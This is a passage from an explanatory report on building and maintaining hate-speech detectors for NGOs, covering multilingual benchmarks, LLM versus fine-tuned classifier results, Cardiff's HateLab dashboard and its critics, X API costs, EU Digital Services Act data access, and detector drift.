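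The best model is still weak. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that moderators could find 60% of hateful tweets by reading the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, about 9,200 a day. At the measured base rate, Nigerians post about 1,470 hateful tweets a day, so the moderators would find about 880, or about one in every ten they read. The researchers consider this workload feasible for a small team, but few NGOs could staff it every day.

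*HateDay* provided a second test on a new random sample. The best openly available Nigerian model had an average precision of 31% on Nigerian tweets, compared with 9% for Perspective. The two projects share a lead researcher and some of their guidelines, so this is not independent evidence, but it suggests that a local detector can keep most of its performance on new posts when the country and definition stay the same.

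The results were less encouraging for other countries. Across all languages and countries, the models averaged 9.4% on random tweets, 40% on academic datasets and 87% on HateCheck's posts. The best results were 11% for Indonesian, 9% for Kenya and 6.5% for Turkish. All of these results are from models available in 2024.

### What carries over

Test templates transfer well to other languages if local people rework them. *Multilingual HateCheck* has 27 of HateCheck's tests for most of its languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapts 22 to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models drafted most of the translations of 655 templates per language, and native speakers corrected them. Twelve native speakers then checked 16,415 of the finished posts, of which 13,579 (83%) remained. The checkers marked about 5% as nonsense, and the researchers dropped others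 because the checkers disagreed or found the wording unnatural.

The templates leave gaps. Both projects dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalents, so neither can show how a model treats insulting words that a community has adopted for itself. In the Southeast Asian tests, models had the most trouble with slang. Local experts drew on national laws to choose the groups, which added people with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam and vulnerable workers in Thailand. The choice of groups still needs checking, because the paper's table leaves out disability for Indonesia, although its text includes it and insults based on disability were common in Indonesia's 2024 elections.

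Annotation guidelines can also be reused across languages and countries. *HateDay* used the same guidelines for 36 annotators in twelve settings. Each team practised on batches of 100 posts until its agreement was high enough. All three annotators then gave the same label to 93.4% of the tweets, though most were obviously harmless. Muhammad and colleagues used common categories for 15 African languages, and agreement ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. A team that reuses a guideline therefore can't assume its annotators will agree as often as the original ones did, and they still need practice rounds.

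Whether combining data helps may also depend on shared guidelines. Training on all 15 African languages together raised the average macro-F1 from 0.765 to 0.782. In the Hebrew experiment, AlephBERT's accuracy on the tweets fell from 68% to 63% when the researchers added the other team's Facebook comments to the training data, although a second model gained two points on the comments when trained on both. Bokaei and colleagues merged 14 datasets with different origins, and the scores for Persian and Malay fell by 16 points each. Merging only languages that had transferred well to each other avoided these drops. The paper reports an average gain of 5.6 points for that method, but the gains in its results table average 2.9.

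Training on several languages together can help when a language has only a few hundred examples of its own. Muhammad and colleagues had 716 training tweets in Algerian Arabic. A model trained on these alone reached a macro-F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.63 when it was trained on all 15 languages. Combining the languages also raised the F1 for Zulu hate speech, which had only 147 tweets in total, from 0.69 to 0.80. Yoruba had 150 hateful tweets, but its score rose only from 0.07 to 0.12, so data from other languages do not always make up for missing examples.

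Methods of finding examples also transfer. Muhammad and colleagues asked social media influencers to have their followers submit abusive words in their own languages through an anonymous form, which gave the team a wider vocabulary. Tonneau and colleagues trained a rough model on 1,607 tweets found mainly with keywords and used it to score 100 million others. They then labelled 100 high-scoring tweets, retrained the model, and repeated this 25 times. About a quarter of the new tweets were hateful, compared with 0.16% of random ones. Of the hateful tweets found this way, 73% contained none of the original keywords, compared with 8% in the first set. A small organisation could follow the same procedure with a much smaller collection and depend less on the words it already knows.

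### Large language models in place of a local classifier

A general-purpose model needs no training, so an NGO could skip most of this work if one could recognise local hate speech. Early results were poor. Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 no definition of hate speech, and its 3.1% on random Nigerian tweets was no better than Perspective's result. *HateDay* tested only small open models from 2024. These results do not describe what current models can do.

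*AfriHate* is a better test because native speakers labelled the data and the prompts contained definitions, including the UN's. The table compares GPT-4o, also from 2024, with the model fine-tuned on all 15 languages. The scores are macro-F1 over the categories hateful, abusive and neutral.

| Language | Fine-tuned model | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
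| Hausa | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Tigrinya | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Yoruba | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Algerian Arabic | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The fine-tuned model scored higher than GPT-4o on average, but GPT-4o scored higher in Yoruba and Algerian Arabic. For Yoruba hate speech alone, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.53, against 0.12 for the fine-tuned model. A shortage of hateful examples can't fully explain these two exceptions, because Zulu had even fewer than Yoruba and the fine-tuned model scored clearly higher there. Twenty examples helped GPT-4o a great deal in Zulu and hardly at all in Hausa. An average over 15 languages is therefore a poor guide for an organisation that works in one of them.

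Wang and Song's results on HateCheck showed that newer models are much stronger, at least in English. In October 2026, Bokaei and colleagues still found that fine-tuned models beat general-purpose ones across all 14 languages, but the only general-purpose models they tested were GPT-4o and two small open ones, so it's unclear how the strongest models of late 2026 would do in Hausa or Tigrinya. The gap has probably narrowed, as it did for English.

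The results for reclaimed slurs in *Policy Over Purpose* showed that agreement with a particular community is a harder test than HateCheck. Some projects want to use general-purpose models instead of people to label training data, which would build any disagreement between those models and the community into the detector. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) notes that earlier work on this idea typically covers a single language and doesn't rigorously compare the results with models trained on human labels.

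A definition in a prompt also contains much less than an NGO's full guideline. Röttger and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other far more when they had detailed guidelines than when they had a short definition, and models may or may not respond the same way. An NGO can test this by giving a current model its whole guideline, with local examples and borderline cases, and comparing the model's labels with its own on a few hundred posts. Running the same posts with only the definition would show whether the guideline makes a difference.

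This test should include at least 300 randomly chosen harmless posts. If the model wrongly flags 15 of them, or 5%, the true rate is probably between about 2.5% and 7.5%. Even at 2.5%, a detector that found 80% of the hate in a stream like Kenya's would be wrong on 94% of the posts it flagged.

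## Use, upkeep and access to data after launch

A detector that passes such a test still needs users, and most detectors built by researchers seem to have few. Wong (2024), in *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?*, argues that policy makers and non-profits have used very little of this work. The main example is a 2017 paper by Davidson and colleagues, who sampled tweets using Hatebase's word list. The paper had 2,861 citations on Google Scholar and two in Overton, a database of policy documents from 188 countries.

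### Why so few organisations use researchers' detectors

Wong assessed 48 detection systems from an earlier review, described in 37 publications according to the abstract and 38 according to the text, all dated 2016 to 2020. Using only public documents about each system's training data, Wong rated whether it met, partly met or did not meet eight ethical principles. Thirty-nine systems met the reliability principle, which mostly required adequate documentation. Forty-six failed the accountability principle, which required signs of participatory design or ethics approval. Only one fully met the fairness principle, largely because most researchers had released training data but nothing a community group could run. Wong credits only the team behind CONAN, a collection of replies written by NGO operators, with building a system alongside the people it was for.

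Wong argues that developers deterred the organisations by making too few ethical decisions while building the systems. The review cannot test this explanation because nearly all the systems scored badly and Wong did not record which ones organisations had used, so there is no group of adopted systems to compare with the rest. Wong concedes that the review cannot determine why engagement is low.

The citation count is also a poor measure of use. A ministry writing about hate crime has little reason to cite a paper on classifiers, and an NGO that runs a classifier rarely writes a policy document about it. Amnesty's partner Element AI tested Davidson and colleagues' classifier on tweets about women politicians, a use that a policy database can easily miss. Still, others share Wong's complaint. The first editorial of Digital Hate Review, a journal launched in September 2026, says that findings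 in the field too rarely reach policy, legal and civic actors.

Cost, staff time and poor fit explain the pattern at least as well as ethics does. Organisations that lack the skills to build a model would need similar skills to turn somebody else's training data into a working tool. They often can't estimate the cost either. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 detection studies, of which only 44.6% reported computing costs. In the Finnish election project, the problem was staff time.

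Other organisations mostly reused parts of the projects described so far that needed no engineer. Umati's written method was taken to Nigeria and Ethiopia, and an Indian digital rights group used Uli's word list. This suggests fit as an explanation, but it is hard to separate from ethics, because working alongside the intended users is both an ethical principle and the obvious way to get a tool that fits.

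### The HateLab dashboard

Cardiff University's HateLab is a good case of what happens without the usual obstacles, because it had money, partners and a product that was free for charities. The criminologist Matthew Williams and the computer scientist Pete Burnap developed its dashboard in 2017. Cardiff University's case study *HateLab*, written for a national assessment of research, lists about £3 million in grants over four projects. The largest was £1,842,478 from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) for 2017 to 2022.

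Dashboard users set up searches, the software collected matching posts from Twitter, and a classifier picked out the hateful ones. The dashboard then showed changes in volume over time, along with topics and hashtags. The lab later added Reddit, 4chan and Telegram. *Tracking hate on social media*, published by UKRI, the public body that includes the ESRC, describes pilots with three partners, whose requirements shaped the design: the Welsh Government, the police's National Online Hate Crime Hub, and Galop, a charity that supports LGBT+ victims of violence.

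Galop tracked homophobic and transphobic comments during the monkeypox outbreak and published messages to dispel the myths it found. The police hub used the dashboard during national events and wrote intelligence reports for police, senior civil servants and MPs. The hub's director, Paul Giannasi, said that before the dashboard his staff were "quickly inundated with irrelevant information".

The Welsh Government searched for hostility to Ukrainian refugees in 2022, after somebody tore down Ukrainian flags in a Pembrokeshire village, and found no hate speech. In the Academy of Social Sciences' *Using AI to tackle online hate crime*, officials said this matched the goodwill reported by other sources. The result may well be right, and knowing there is no hostility helps people who manage community tensions. But the officials had chosen the search terms themselves, and the wrong terms could also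 have returned nothing.

In early 2026, someone used freedom of information law to ask what Wales had gained from the dashboard. Welsh Government's *ATISN 26756* (2026), a reply to one request, states that the government paid nothing, that its access ended in October 2022, and that it holds no search terms or saved outputs. In a second reply, Welsh Government's *Complaint in respect of ATISN 26695* (2026), a director found only one document on file that mentions the dashboard, and that document contains no dashboard data. This reply dates the access from April 2021, but Cardiff's case study, which covers the years to 2020, already describes Welsh officials as current users.

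Officials may have acted on the dashboard without leaving a record, for example by telephoning a colleague about what they saw. The government also declined to search four years of community cohesion correspondence, where any findings would most likely be, because the search would have cost more than the £600 legal limit. Nobody can now check what the dashboard changed in Wales. Neither reply includes the reason access ended. Price cannot have been the reason, though the main ESRC grant was due to finish the same year.

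Evidence of the dashboard's effects consists mostly of testimonials. Cardiff reports faster responses and better support for victims, but its only source is Giannasi and it gives no figures. His estimate of about £500,000 in savings covers the dashboard, cloud and data services and an evaluation of how the hub put the system into practice, so it seems to reflect the value of free services more than a reduction in hate. Neither Cardiff's case study nor the accounts from UKRI and the Academy give an error rate. By contrast, the University of Trento's eCrime research group (2020) included a chapter of assessment in its report on Hatemeter, a platform for countering anti-Muslim hate in Italy, France and Britain.

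### From laboratory to company

Williams and Burnap founded Nisien.ai in 2023 to commercialise the technology, now called Hero. UKRI's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to tackle online hate* reports that the company received seed investment from two Welsh public funds in March 2025 and has grown to 19 employees. It has advised TikTok, monitored abuse around the Eurovision Song Contest and worked to protect Welsh footballers. It is also adapting the technology for Airbus, to detect altered images of war damage.

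The Academy says charities that cannot afford to monitor hate themselves get the dashboard free. Grants originally paid for access by "a small group of civil society organisations", Williams writes in *Novel research with real-world impact*, a piece for the Alfred Landecker Foundation, one of the funders. A company with paying clients may keep the software running longer than another grant would. But it also has reason to improve the detector for those clients first, and a football association needs to detect abuse of players more than a new slur for asylum seekers. Galop helped shape the tool but does not own it, so it has less control over it than the Hrant Dink Foundation has over pari.

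### The charge of surveillance

In December 2023, the online magazine *spiked* published Osborne's *Inside the dystopian 'HateLab' that's surveilling social media*, which attacks the project. Osborne does not object to mocking bigots, but complains that hate is a subjective category that now includes mainstream opinions, such as support for Brexit, and that HateLab gives its data to the police, who can punish people for speech.

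Osborne gives no example of the dashboard leading the police to pursue someone or a platform to remove a post. The dashboard's defenders can add that partners saw only totals, since X's *HateLab*, a promotional page from when the company was still Twitter, describes "aggregate data" for approved partners. Counting hateful posts in a region intrudes much less on the people who wrote them than a file of names would.

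That defence is incomplete, because Cardiff also says it designed the dashboard for "targeting counter-speech at repeat perpetrators", which requires knowing which accounts they use. Williams replies that debate is the best way to fight hate and that free speech is essential. Hero now suggests replies meant to change an author's behaviour, and UKRI cites independent research in which this cut negative interactions by up to 65% in test environments. But Hero also lets clients hide or remove posts.

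HateLab's classifier presumably flags speech well below the criminal threshold, so much of what it counts is lawful. Counting lawful speech is acceptable for a charity planning a campaign but harder to defend for a police unit, as the backlash in Finland showed. HateLab could answer most of the criticism by publishing its definition of hate speech and stating which partners can see individual accounts.

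### What X charges

In 2020, Twitter presented HateLab as a success story on a page that invited other researchers to apply for academic access. Friday Research (2026) reports that X ended the academic access programme in 2023. Developers then had to choose between plans at $200 and $5,000 a month, according to heise online's *Usage-based instead of flat rate*.

In February 2026 X moved to charging by use. OpenTweet (2026), a vendor of X tools, puts the price at about $0.005 for each post read. X caps this plan at 3 million posts a month, which would cost about $15,000, and reading more requires a negotiated X Enterprise contract. The table applies this price to collections the size of those in earlier projects.

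| Collection | Posts | Cost at $0.005 each |
|---|---|---|
| *HateDay*, random tweets for one language | 20,000 | $100 |
| Uli, tweets gathered for labelling | 1.3 million | $6,500 |
| Italian Map of Intolerance, 2025 | 2 million | $10,000 |
| ADL, 1% of one week's English tweets | 4.4 million | $22,000, and over the monthly cap |

Small studies have become cheaper than under the old plans, but continuous monitoring is too expensive for most charities. The cost is higher still when hate speech is rare. If 0.2% of posts in a stream are hateful, an NGO must buy about 500 posts to find one, which costs $2.50 before the cost of reviewing them. Keyword searches lower that cost but, like any word list, miss hate speech that doesn't use the listed terms.

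X still gives free access to "for-good public utility apps", according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). A hate-speech monitor might qualify, but X decides, and the monitor's findings may embarrass X. The paid plan also suits monitors poorly, since its terms, quoted in Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026), describe it as meant for hobbyists, prototypes and applications with few users. Some projects, such as Vox in Italy, now pay an intermediary. 7amleh's count of hateful Hebrew posts apparently fell as its access shrank.

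### What the Digital Services Act offers

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue has long argued that access to data should be a right. In *We need transparency, not censorship, to address hate speech and other harms*, its head, Havlicek (2023), points out that left and right both accuse platforms of bias, and that nobody can settle the matter without seeing how platforms moderate and rank posts.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has bound the largest platforms since August 2023, creates a right of access to platform data in two forms. Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts and their view counts. Researchers at non-profit bodies can apply directly to the platform if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. Article 40(4) covers data that only the platform holds. A national regulator vets those applications, under detailed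 rules in force since October 2025, and applicants must belong to a research organisation. The Act's preamble allows these to include civil society groups that do scientific research, but a small charity would probably need a university partner.

Platforms have been slow to comply with their duty to give researchers access to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. More than two years after the duty took effect, an NGO's access still depended heavily on the company it wanted to study.

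The right also covers only research on systemic risks within the EU. An Italian or Finnish project easily meets this condition, but Galop, 7amleh or the Indonesian monitors would have to show that hatred in their own countries creates a risk inside the EU.

Under Article 22, a national regulator can name an organisation a "trusted flagger" if it has shown expertise in finding illegal content, is independent of the platforms, and works accurately and objectively. Platforms then have to handle its reports first. The status brings no funding and covers only illegal content, which leaves out most of what the detectors in Turkey, India and Indonesia were built to find. If a flagger sends many inaccurate reports, the platform can tell the regulator, which suspends the status while it investigates. An organisation that forwarded flags from a detector with 9% precision without reading them would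 soon risk suspension.

### Why detectors go out of date

Welsh officials told UKRI that abusive users often choose coded words, and a detector can miss new ones. Suppose an NGO trained a detector in 2024, when people were calling Orvans "magpies". Moderators learn the word, and hostile writers switch to "collectors". The detector's recall falls because its training data has no hateful examples of "collectors". Staff see false alarms when they review flagged posts, but they don't see the posts the detector misses. If recall drops from 0.80 to 0.60 while the amount of hate stays the same, the detector finds a quarter fewer hateful posts, and the NGO's chart appears to show that hate has declined.

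Besides adding new examples, someone has to find old ones whose labels are out of date and relabel or remove them. The 2024 data may contain posts about collectors that annotators correctly marked harmless at the time, and these now teach the model to treat similar posts as harmless when they may not be.

XtremeSpeech paid its fact-checkers €1.50 for each new passage and €1 for each further label. At those rates, 2,000 new posts with three labels each would cost €7,000. HateLab avoids part of that cost by exchanging its technology for partners' data and expertise, though this takes up the charities' staff time. Williams says that experts' insights go into routine updates.

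Labelling data costs less than maintaining a tool. HateLab's largest grant works out at roughly £370,000 a year, though it paid for research as well as software. Few funders seem willing to pay for maintenance on that scale once a tool is no longer new. When the HATEDEMICS grant ended, the EU was already funding ECLIPSE to develop new kinds of reply. The Sentinel Project has retired Hatebase, and Tattle has retired Uli's classifier.

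An NGO that uses a general-purpose language model can keep its definition in a prompt and add "collectors" to the guideline in a minute, without retraining. But the supplier can alter the model or withdraw it, as Google is doing with Perspective, so the NGO has to test again after every change. Testing requires recent local posts with trustworthy labels. At XtremeSpeech's rates, 500 posts with three labels each would cost €1,750, and the NGO would need to replace some of them every year.
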